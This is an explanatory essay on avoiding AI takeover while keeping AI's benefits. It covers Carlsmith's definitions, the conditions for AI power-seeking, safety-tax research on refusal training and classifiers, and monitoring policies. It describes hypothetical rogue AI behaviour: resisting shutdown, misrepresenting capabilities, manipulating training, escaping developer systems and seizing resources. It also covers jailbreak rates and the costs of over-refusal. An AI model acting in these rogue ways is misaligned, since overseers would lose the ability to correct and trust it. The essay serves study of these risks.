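# Avoiding AI takeover while still obtaining the benefits of advanced AI

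## What it means to prevent takeover and still have the benefits

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive power over humanity through actions that neither their developers nor their users intended. Some authors call it "loss of control". Not building very capable AI would avoid this risk, but people want the benefits such systems could bring to medicine, science and many other fields. Several companies are working to build them, and if the careful ones stop, less careful developers may continue. The practical problem is therefore to prevent takeover while keeping AI useful enough to secure most of its potential benefits.

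*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an early 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, splits this requirement into two goals, Safety and Benefits, and attaches conditions to each. Carlsmith has an Oxford doctorate in philosophy and, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave. He wrote the essay before taking that job, which he announced in November 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and he writes the series for himself, not for his employer. The connection is still worth knowing because Anthropic sells AI agents and his framework treats access to what such agents can do as a goal.

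### Agents, misalignment and the seizure of power

An AI agent is a system that makes plans and carries them out. A language model that drafts a business plan on request isn't necessarily an agent, because it may not choose its words by predicting and comparing their effects. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the second essay of the series, Carlsmith lists what an agent needs before it could seek power dangerously. It must be able to search over plans and choose one by some criteria. Its planning must drive what it does in the case at hand, and it must stick to a plan long enough to finish it. Its search must also find a plan that involves grabbing power, which requires a good model of the world and of its own place in it. Finally, its motives must give at least some weight to an outcome in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes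 to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to break into other people's computers for extra processing power.

Words such as "motive" and "want" describe how the system ranks its options. Nothing in the argument depends on whether it feels anything.

An AI is misaligned when its aims lead it to act against what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, uses a broader definition that includes goals that conflict with the intentions of "society more broadly". An AI that faithfully helps a fraudster is misaligned under the broader definition but not the narrower one. The narrower definition is the one that matters for takeover.

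The usual explanation for why a misaligned AI would seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to accumulate money would both do better with more computers, more funds and nobody able to switch them off. Some philosophers deny that anyone has established a strong enough version of this claim. Carlsmith accepts the idea but thinks that people, including himself in earlier work, have left it too vague. The usefulness of power gives an AI some reason to seize it, but whether that reason is sufficient depends on everything else the AI weighs.

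His example is an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks her chances are about even. Success brings $10 million and a life on the run under another name, while failure may bring the police. Her choice turns on how content she is with her job (satisfaction, S), how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition, A), how much she minds the lying and stealing along the way (inhibition, I) and how much she dreads a failed attempt (failure aversion, F). With p for her chance of success, one can write the comparison roughly like this. She steals if

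p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

This simplifies his account, since he does not assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value. But the inequality makes it easy to follow the classic argument for alarm, which concerns an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. In the extreme version, the AI can take over very easily and by many different paths. Then p is close to 1, so F drops out, and I shrinks because the AI can probably find a path that its inhibitions do not block. The condition reduces to A > S, so the AI takes over if it ranks a world under its own control even slightly above the best alternative. Without such an advantage, all four terms matter, and getting from "power would be useful" to "the AI will seize it" takes a good deal more argument. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the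 first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if capabilities rise very fast. He also thinks this is far from obvious, because that agent will arrive in a world that slightly weaker AIs have already changed.

Carlsmith describes an AI as having "gone rogue" when it behaves in certain ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its capabilities, manipulating its training, escaping from the developer's computers, or acquiring money or other resources without permission. Takeover happens when rogue behaviour reaches a large enough scale and people, with whatever well-behaved AIs they have, fail to correct it. He prefers the phrase "loss of control" because "takeover" suggests one coordinated plot. AIs with different aims could go rogue separately, keep fighting and trading with one another, and still collectively hold all the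 power, just as humans became the dominant species without any one group organising it.

Several AI systems could go rogue without working together. For example, company A's best model might go rogue, and then company B's model might do the same for separate reasons when people turn to it for help. This possibility undercuts the idea that rival AIs will keep each other in check. Predicting it also requires more explanation than predicting a single plot, because one has to say why several systems from different makers are all misaligned and why they all go rogue within the same period. A long gap would give people time to catch the first case and fix the rest.

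Takeovers also differ in how much power people had already given to AIs. At one extreme, a lab confines a new system to a secure test environment and never puts it to use, but the system escapes and takes over anyway. At the other, people have already put AIs in charge of companies, courts and armies when the AIs begin to ignore instructions. Most plausible cases fall between these extremes. For example, an AI that does most of a lab's security work is well placed to sabotage it.

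The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, records wide disagreement among experts about how likely an AI takeover is and how severe it would be. It treats takeover as requiring both the capabilities to escape oversight and a propensity to use them that way. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the report judged that agents could not yet act alone for long enough to bring about a takeover, but warned that the length of time they could do so was increasing rapidly. That judgement is eight months old and predates the strongest current models.

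### Why the useful properties are the dangerous ones

Almost all the conditions for dangerous power-seeking are also things that customers pay for. Carlsmith points out that companies are trying to make AIs into good assistants and employees, and a good employee plans, follows through and cares how things turn out. An agent needs those abilities to design and run an experiment or to finish a week-long programming project. Some jobs, such as helping a company grow over the next five years or looking after a retirement portfolio, also require thinking years ahead. To do such jobs well, an AI needs to understand how institutions and computer networks work, and that understanding would also let it see ways around them.

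The speed, tools and money that make an AI useful also make it harder to control. An AI that does research faster than any human team can also act faster than people can check. It needs credentials and a budget to book a laboratory, pay a supplier and run code on a server, and it can use them for things its owner never asked for. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," says Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. He explains that a person sees each answer a chatbot gives, whereas an agent may work on a problem for hours or days.

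If people didn't want advanced AI to do any work, containing it would be much simpler, because they could keep it in a sealed box with no way to affect anything. Carlsmith concludes that the full safety problem arises only because people want to use the system, which means giving it options that make a difference in the world. Some uses also require the AI to seek power. An AI that runs a company has to win customers, raise capital and outbid rivals, which are all ways of gaining power, so its makers cannot train it to avoid power altogether. They have to train it to avoid only the kinds they did not intend, which is a much finer distinction to teach.

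The overlap is large but not complete. Many useful tasks are short, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that optimise over an unlimited future. He expects that systems lacking at least one of the dangerous properties could still do much useful thinking. But he warns that a system can acquire long-range aims that its designers neither wanted nor expected.

### Safety and Benefits

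Carlsmith uses "Safety" to mean only avoiding an AI takeover. If terrorists get an obedient AI to design a pathogen for them, the result is a catastrophe but not a failure of Safety.

Having the benefits means having access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. By "superintelligent" he means vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task where that is possible, which excludes noughts and crosses. A system that only just meets this description is enough. The benefits are whatever good such systems could do if they tried and if people let them. He mentions curing diseases, ending poverty and radically better science, but he does not fix a list, partly because experiments and construction take time however clever the AI is.

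The word "main" allows some slack. Other sources of skilled thinking might be slower or more expensive than superintelligent agents, and Carlsmith asks only that they get into the rough ballpark. How far short they fall depends on what limits progress toward a given benefit. If the main obstacle to curing cancer is the time experiments take, a fast-running AI only a little better than a human scientist might get there almost as soon as a superintelligence. If the obstacle is hard thinking, the gap could be wide. A safety tax, the extra time, money or other resources a safe AI needs to do the same work as an unsafe one, can also put a project outside that ballpark. Carlsmith considers a thousandfold slowdown in use a very serious problem.

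He also deliberately excludes some supposed benefits. Telling an AI to rule the world and never accept correction again would make sense only if its values were exactly right. He does not count any good that might come of that among the "main" benefits. He also does not specify what share of the total good is required or how much delay is acceptable, so in intermediate cases people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether Benefits holds.

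"Access" requires only that some humans have the necessary cognitive labour available and be able to use it for these purposes if they choose. A civilisation that could have used safe superintelligence to end cancer, but used it for something else, has met the condition. The goal is to secure the opportunity, and how people use it is a question for politics and ethics.

Carlsmith cares most about transition benefits, the ways well-directed AI could help the arrival of more advanced AI go better. AI might help design the next generation of systems safely, or tell people honestly that this cannot be done. It might also help deal with reckless developers elsewhere, improve negotiation between governments, or advise on ethical questions that nobody has faced before. Benefits such as curing cancer fall outside this category. Because AI well short of superintelligence might provide much of the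 transition benefits, he sees a case for aiming for that level of AI first.

### Three outcomes and three routes

Carlsmith distinguishes three outcomes. Any takeover is *failure*, whatever good came before it. Safety without Benefits is *costly non-failure*, and Safety with Benefits is *victory*. He agrees with most people that a world that never builds advanced AI and never suffers a takeover is safe, but he calls this outcome costly because it gives up the benefits.

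He then classifies how people got there. They *avoid* the alignment problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if such agents exist and no takeover follows, but people cannot safely elicit the agents' main useful abilities. They *solve* it if no takeover follows and people can safely elicit those abilities. By eliciting an ability, he means getting the performance that the AI would deliver if it tried its best to do the task in the way people want. The table gives examples of how routes and outcomes combine.

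| Route | Victory | Costly non-failure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Large numbers of fast AIs, each only somewhat better than a human expert, do the medical research | Governments halt development, and no other source of skilled thinking takes its place |
| Handling | Superintelligent agents do mathematics in a sealed facility, while weaker AIs and people do the medicine and engineering | Superintelligent agents do mathematics in a sealed facility, and nothing else is good enough for the rest |
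| Solving | Superintelligent agents work across science and government as honest assistants under human direction | Ruled out by the definition |

When Carlsmith wrote, humanity was still avoiding the problem, but without getting the benefits of advanced AI. He wants to find paths to "victory", which means preventing takeover while gaining those benefits. If necessary, he would accept "costly non-failure", which means preventing takeover but giving up some of the benefits.

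Solving the problem, in Carlsmith's sense, does not require the AI to have good motives. A lab that got excellent work out of a hostile superintelligence purely through restrictions and surveillance would have solved it. Some would reasonably object to calling this a solution, since it would last only as long as the controls held. The definition also does not require that people can go on to build ever more powerful systems safely, that safety last forever, or that an AI share every value its makers would endorse after long reflection. Carlsmith sets these aside as stricter standards. He does require what he calls adequately competitive safety, meaning a safety tax low enough, given the actual rivals, that no takeover results. Even so, the definition describes one actor's position at one moment, so a developer can solve the problem too late, when a rogue AI from elsewhere is already loose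 or a less careful competitor is about to release one.

### Hard cases

Suppose people trust a superintelligence only with mathematics. Whether this is victory depends on what others can do with its theorems. Benefits holds if ordinary researchers and weaker AIs can use them to do most of what a superintelligence would have done in medicine and engineering, and fails otherwise. The mathematics may also help with safety research. In his summary of the series, Carlsmith includes research that people can check by formal methods among the kinds of safety work he is most hopeful about handing to AI. A machine that only produced proofs might therefore supply part of the transition benefits.

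A harder case is a totalitarian regime that has safe superintelligence but uses it to spy on its citizens rather than to cure diseases. Some humans could still direct the system to cure diseases, so the access condition is met and the outcome counts as a victory. Carlsmith accepts this and adds that victories in his sense can still be bad overall. He has good reason to define victory this way, because engineers can find out whether an AI does what its operators ask but cannot guarantee that the operators will ask for anything decent. A definition that combined the two would count every bad government as an engineering failure. The drawback is that "some humans" can mean one dictator. A reader who thinks the point of the benefits is that people generally receive them will want a stronger condition that requires reasonably widespread access. Under that condition, the dictator's world is at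 best a costly non-failure.

If he hands his armies to an AI general and orders an invasion, the general is not rogue, because he intended the conquest. It would be rogue if he ordered the troops home and it refused. By the same rule, an AI that a doomsday cult builds to destroy the world is not rogue if it does so. It might behave just as a rogue AI would, but the remedy is different. Better control over what AIs do would stop the disobedient general but would do nothing about the cult.

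Another odd consequence of defining the benefits in terms of access is that it separates two laws with the same effect on patients. Suppose one country has built safe superintelligence but forbids doctors to use it, while another could build the same system but forbids its development. Patients in both countries get nothing, yet the first country has access because it only has to lift its ban, while the second does not have the cognitive labour available. This distinction seems defensible, because a country can lift a ban on use in an afternoon, but would still have years of work to do after lifting a ban on development.

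Carlsmith allows for the benefits to come from better human minds, through brain-computer interfaces, biological enhancement or high-fidelity brain emulation. Emulation means running the relevant structure of a particular human brain on a computer. He counts emulations as humans, so a world that used them instead of superintelligent agents to reach the main benefits would have avoided the problem and won. His rationale, in the third essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, is that enhanced humans start out with human motives, which people have long experience of, and that emulations, unlike even enhanced biological brains, can run fast and in many copies, as an AI can.

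But an emulation that runs very fast in a million copies would have much of the power that makes superintelligent agents frightening. If it seized control, that would count under the definition as a human coup, not a failure of Safety. Carlsmith concedes that more capable humans should have to meet higher standards of trust, and that emulation would bring its own risks. Classifying emulations as human is reasonable as a prediction about their motives, but it gives very little reason to worry less about their power.

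Finally, suppose that people willingly hand power to AIs. They appoint AIs as chief executives, then judges, then ministers, and perhaps grant them legal rights, until AIs run civilisation, having only ever acted as their users and designers intended. Carlsmith does not count this as a takeover. He distinguishes power held by rogue AIs from power held by anyone else, including law-abiding AI citizens whom no human controls. The transfer may still be a terrible idea, and it avoids being a takeover only if it involves no manipulation or coercion.

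Other authors draw the boundary differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems. The paper assesses only the active, unintended kind, which is close to Carlsmith's definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which ties control to setting and achieving goals, concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this potential has long existed.

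The narrow definition is better for judging whether a precaution prevents takeover, because developers can test for rogue behaviour and guard against it. It would be a poor guide to whether the future is going well. The two problems are also connected, because every willing transfer of power to AI makes later rogue behaviour more effective. For example, an AI police force that turned on the public would already have weapons, while another rogue AI might first have to acquire them.

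A complete handover is also hard to fit to the definition of Benefits. If the AI government cured every disease but humans could no longer tell it what to do, people would enjoy the benefits without having access to them in Carlsmith's sense, which is the reverse of the situation of the dictator's citizens. He does not discuss this case, but he says he hopes for people who still try to understand and shape their situation, with AIs as helpers. That suggests he would not count permanent retirement as victory, even if it were comfortable.

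### Whether benefits belong in the requirement at all

One might say that safety is the whole requirement and that benefits are a separate, optional good. Carlsmith's priorities point that way, since he never counts losing the benefits as failure and wants giving up or long delaying some of them to remain an option. Takeover would presumably be permanent, whereas a benefit that people forgo this decade may still be available in the next, so if one of the two has to give way, it should be the benefits.

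However, preventing takeover is an odd requirement on its own, because anyone can meet it by doing nothing. Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Staying outside is safe, but it would be strange to call it a technique for exploring caves. Likewise, a precaution that prevents takeover by making AI useless doesn't solve the developers' problem, which is how to get the benefits of AI safely. Giving up those benefits can be the right decision, but people who defend it should acknowledge that they are giving them up and count the loss.

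Delaying advanced AI causes real losses. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith names two potential harms of delay, one to people alive now and one to civilisation's security against existential risks more broadly. Some of the harm to people alive now would be permanent, since a postponed cure comes too late for a patient who dies this year. He nonetheless thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold AI development back quite a lot. Treating the benefits as a goal therefore does not commit anyone to hurrying.

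Transition benefits differ because they serve Safety itself. If we are safe today without them, that is because nobody has built the dangerous systems yet, and the threat from future systems remains. If safe AI could help researchers control those systems, or help governments agree to delay building them, then giving up that help makes a later takeover more likely. Whether a world could stay safe indefinitely without it is a separate question. But at least this part of Benefits is not optional for anyone who cares about safety beyond the next few years, and a precaution that blocks AI from doing safety research has a safety downside too.

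One could argue that losing the benefits of advanced AI forever would be as great a catastrophe as takeover. Carlsmith's 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, explains existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future. Permanently renouncing everything advanced technology could offer might destroy a large part of it. This argument has some force against a ban that nobody could ever lift, but much less against an ordinary pause or a treaty that later governments can amend, since people could still obtain the benefits later. Even a permanent ban would leave humans alive and in charge of a world they could keep improving by other means, while a takeover might not.

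Obtaining the benefits may also raise a moral problem unrelated to takeover. Carlsmith thinks that AIs might well be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. If they are, the surveillance, confinement and alteration that make them safe to use could be seriously wrong, and he fears that his own work may help to entrench such treatment. He assumes in the series that people should at least know how to prevent rogue behaviour, and treats when they may use that knowledge as a separate question. A society that decided it could obtain the benefits only by mistreating AIs would have a reason to forgo them even if there were no risk of takeover. This makes it hard to treat Benefits as a requirement equal to Safety.

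On the most defensible reading, Safety is the test for ruling options out, and Benefits is the basis for ranking the rest. The exception is transition benefits, which partly count towards Safety because later safety may depend on them. Between two precautions that lower the risk of takeover equally, people should choose the one that leaves AI more useful. When one precaution is safer and the other leaves AI more useful, the definitions don't settle the choice, because no real precaution brings the risk to zero and somebody has to decide how much risk a given benefit is worth. Carlsmith says he will not try to work out that trade-off in detail.

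## What safety costs in usefulness

To decide how much risk to accept for a benefit, we need to know how much of that benefit a precaution would take away. This loss is the safety tax, which many researchers call the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes lost performance as well as extra time, computing and money. The tax is only the difference from an unsafe system, so it is zero if a safe model and an unsafe one would both cost a billion dollars to train and do the same work equally well.

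If the alignment tax is zero, making an AI system safe takes away none of its usefulness, so a developer has no reason to use an unsafe version. The developer must choose between an unsafe AI and no AI if the tax is so high that safety removes all of the system's usefulness. People could then get the benefits safely only from another source, such as the weaker AIs or enhanced humans in Carlsmith's scheme. According to LessWrong, the real tax will probably fall somewhere in between.

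For lost performance alone, *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to behave safely, gives an exact definition. Let J(θ₀) be the model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards. Then

safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ) if the score fell, and zero otherwise.

If a model's score drops from 60% to 50% after safety training, the tax is ten percentage points. This calculation attributes the whole drop to safety training, which is fair only if nothing else changed between the two measurements. It also leaves out how much safer the model became, so the tax alone isn't enough to judge whether the precaution was worthwhile.

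### The forms of the tax

Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the cost of development and the time added before release. He suggests converting lost performance into the extra computing needed to make up for it, which has a price. If the safer model writes worse answers, but the better of two attempts is as good as one answer from the unsafe model, it has to run twice and the tax is 100%. If one task in ten needs four attempts and the rest need one, the average is 1.3 attempts and the tax is 30%. Leike gives 40%, because he counts all four attempts instead of the three extra ones. The conversion works only for losses that more attempts can repair, and a model that refuses to discuss viruses will probably refuse however many times it is run.

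In practice the tax can take several forms, some of which a developer pays once and others every time someone uses the system.

| Form | Example | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Lower performance | A model trained to refuse weapons questions gets more mathematics wrong | Every task |
| Extra computing | A second AI checks each answer | Every task |
| Slower work | An agent waits for permission before it runs a program | Every step that needs permission |
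| Wrongly refused tasks | A filter blocks a nurse's question about a toxin | Every mistaken block |
| Human review | An engineer reads the code an agent wrote | Every change |
| Research | Staff design a safer training method | Mostly once |
| Later release | Testing holds back a finished model for three months | Once per model |

A safety method can keep an AI competitive in some ways but not others. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes performance, cost and how soon the AI is ready. It guesses that training AIs to have human values would barely affect performance and cost little, but would arrive late because it is harder to get right than other approaches.

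Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT, the aligned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The work took about nine months for GPT-3 and, once the team had the code and data, about three months for a later model. But he warns against projecting this trend forward, because at some point more capable models will need new techniques, particularly for hard tasks where people will struggle to judge the models' work.

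Whether the safety tax ever ends depends on the problem. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt compares fire safety, where builders can keep using fire-resistant materials even in much larger buildings, with computer security, where every advance creates new vulnerabilities. He measures the tax as spending on safety divided by spending on capability, so a 10% tax means $10 on safety for every $100 on making the system more powerful. He asks how high the tax must be at each level of capability to keep the technology safe. Problems that can be solved once need a burst of spending followed by very little. Others need a constant share forever, and many need both, with a peak while researchers look for the main solution and a lower permanent tax afterwards. He expects AI's peak to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, a low tax on today's models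 doesn't imply a low tax on models that could take over.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. Companies and governments can accept the tax and not deploy a system until it is aligned. The EA Forum's entry on the subject includes persuading individual developers to do this and helping groups of them coordinate. Alternatively, researchers can reduce the tax by putting more effort into kinds of AI that are easier to align, or by finding ways to align the kinds developers already use, until the tax is small enough that developers would choose a safe version anyway.

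The two responses support each other, since people are easier to persuade to accept a smaller tax. Reducing the tax takes research that may fail and that someone has to fund before anyone benefits, and people still have to be willing to accept whatever tax remains.

The tolerable tax also depends on what the AI is for. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling a language model, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. He would accept a much higher tax on AI that does alignment research, which is one of Carlsmith's transition benefits. If the research needed to align a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. Leike concludes that even a tenfold or hundredfold loss of performance could be acceptable for this work, provided the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the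 next. Delay would still matter, because the research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe.

### Usefulness against risk

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run its computer systems and is comparing four policies. The figures are invented. Usefulness is the share of the unrestricted agent's work that the company still gets, and risk is the chance that the agent causes a takeover over a fixed period.

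| Policy | Usefulness (invented) | Takeover risk (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | 100 | 10% |
| Automatic monitor, with people checking what it flags | 90 | 4% |
| Human approval of every action | 40 | 5% |
| No use | 0 | 0% |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Here the monitor dominates human approval, because it gives the company more than twice as much work at a lower risk. Approval does badly because the example assumes that people who face thousands of requests a day stop reading them. Nobody should choose human approval, however they weigh safety against usefulness. The other three policies form the safety–usefulness frontier. Switching from one of these to another always improves one score and worsens the other, so the choice among them depends on what people value.

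The steps along the frontier differ in how much usefulness they give up for each percentage point of risk removed. Adding the monitor gives up 10 points of usefulness to remove 6 percentage points of risk. Going from the monitor to no use gives up 90 points to remove the last 4. Someone could reasonably take the first step and refuse the second, but someone who finds a 4% chance of takeover intolerable should take both.

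Now suppose researchers build a better monitor, which misses less and raises fewer false alarms. On a strict setting it gives a usefulness of 90 and a risk of 1%, and on a loose setting 98 and 4%. Either setting dominates the old monitor, so the frontier has moved outward. But a company that chooses the loose setting uses the whole improvement to gain usefulness and leaves the risk where it was. Reducing the safety tax means that people give up less usefulness for the same level of safety, but they still have to choose the safer setting.

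Real choices are less clear because nobody can measure the risk of takeover this precisely. If human approval actually reduced the risk to 2%, it would rejoin the frontier as a slow but safer option. Cotton-Barratt draws this uncertainty as contours, each showing the spending needed to keep risk below some level. For a problem that engineers understand well, the contours lie close together, and a little more spending reduces the risk a lot. For AI they may be far apart. The zero in the last row covers only the risk from this company's agent, and a rival's agent could still take over.

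### When alignment made models more useful

In early experiments, making models safer reduced their usefulness very little. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested the simplest method available, which was to put 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, before every request. In these conversations, an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The team at Anthropic tried this on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. On two programming tests, the smaller models did worse with the added text, presumably because it confused them, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a language-prediction test, models of every size scored slightly worse with the text, though changes in formatting affected scores much more.

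Such a text uses computing power every time the model processes it. Askell and colleagues therefore trained models to behave without the text roughly as they did with it, which replaced the repeated computation with a single round of training. Contractors who compared the two versions preferred the one with the full text about 53% of the time, so removing the text may have slightly reduced quality. The team also warned that stronger methods might have larger drawbacks.

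For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank GPT-3's answers. They trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used its predictions as a reward to train GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

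This training made the model worse at answering questions about a text and at translating French into English. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training material reversed most of this decline. The model then beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but still lagged in reading comprehension and translation. The main reward-based training run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's higher estimate of 5–20% also includes labour and research.

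Alignment made the models more useful here because it mostly meant training them to do what customers asked. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is more likely to reduce its usefulness than training it to be helpful.

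### The price of refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues measured what happens when such a model learns to refuse harmful requests. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. In one version of the training data, the responses contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. In the other, from the SafeChain dataset, the responses contained long reasoning. They then tested the models on competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To measure safety, they counted harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

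| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long safety reasoning added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the model had gained from learning to reason. Long safety reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left almost a third of the answers harmful. None of the four models was both safer and more accurate than another, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this order of training. A model can also lose usefulness without becoming safer. When they gave the long safety reasoning to another model, LIMO32B, its score on GPQA fell from 49.5% to 41.4% and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from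 29.5% to 30.5%.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the short refusals and changed how the model learned them. Huang and colleagues had let training adjust every number in the network. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each table of numbers W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

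B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α controls the size of the correction. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, but with r = 1 the correction needs only 8,192. The idea is that a model can learn to refuse by changing in very few directions, while full training also disturbs many others that its reasoning depends on.

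On three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA made the answers about as safe as full training did, and reasoning stayed close to its original level. Accuracy dropped slightly on a few tests, and the smallest model improved. Setting r to 1 was enough. This is good evidence that much of the tax in the earlier experiment came from the training method, since the refusals were the same. The experiments did not include attempts to trick the models into answering. LoRA also did not work well on an ordinary instruction-following model, which fits the paper's theory that it protects only skills spread across many directions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also favours LoRA and treats the lost performance as a kind of forgetting.

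A second possible explanation is that models lose reasoning ability when they learn from safety examples in another model's style. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on short refusals cut its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they instead trained it on examples it had rewritten in its own words, it scored 48.7%, though its average safety score was 96.3% rather than 99.5%. On another dataset, rewriting the examples doubled the reasoning score from 21.1% to 42.3% with no loss in average safety, and on a third it added only 3.4 points. The method clearly helps, but the model still loses at least nine points on reasoning. The replication is also not fully independent, because Tiansheng Huang worked on both this paper and the one that first reported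 the effect.

In *SAVeR²*, the model first learns to reason about safety, then practises on moderately difficult examples and receives rewards that a program can verify.

These experiments used fairly small open models and small sets of safety examples, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much usefulness a frontier model would lose through safety training. They show that teaching a model the same refusals can severely reduce its usefulness or barely affect it, depending on the teaching method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that safety must reduce usefulness.

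Reasoning tests also miss some of the ways alignment training can make a model less useful. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites evidence that this training makes a model's answers less varied and its confidence a less reliable sign of whether it is right. A mathematics exam wouldn't reveal the loss of variety if each question has one correct answer, but a scientist looking for twenty different hypotheses might notice it.

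### What filters cost to run

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. Anthropic does this with classifiers, AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in automated tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use.

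The first step was to improve the protection with a classifier that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. This used about 50% more compute than the old system. To reduce that, a smaller classifier was added in front, which reads every exchange and passes on only the suspicious tenth. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the small one uses a third of that, the pair uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The small classifier can raise false alarms quite often, because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

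In the final version, the first check is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, which the computer has already calculated in producing the answer. The whole system uses less than a fortieth of the computing that the improved classifier needs alone. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%, which roughly fits the other figures, since 23% times 1.5 divided by 40 is 0.9%. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged one in 2,000 exchanges, compared with about one in 260 before. It also resisted attacks better, so both safety and usefulness improved.

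These figures come entirely from employees of the company that sells the product. If they are accurate, the loss of usefulness is very small. Even 23% is small compared with the thousandfold slowdown that worries Carlsmith.

A rate per exchange can still understate how often a filter disrupts an agent's work. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering the filter, a job with 500 exchanges would have a 22% chance of at least one interruption. Anthropic says the checks on its newest models also cover files and search results, so something an agent reads can trigger a block even if the user's request was harmless.

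### One model under two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic started selling one model as two products. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of approved organisations. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the extra safeguards didn't change the price. They made Fable 5 less useful when a classifier stopped a user's request and passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

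Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than would be ideal. Another safeguard limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first this safeguard lowered performance without users being able to see it. The company later changed the policy and began switching users to the weaker model visibly instead. A hidden loss of performance is worse for users than a visible one of the same size, because they can't take the job elsewhere if they don't know anything is wrong.

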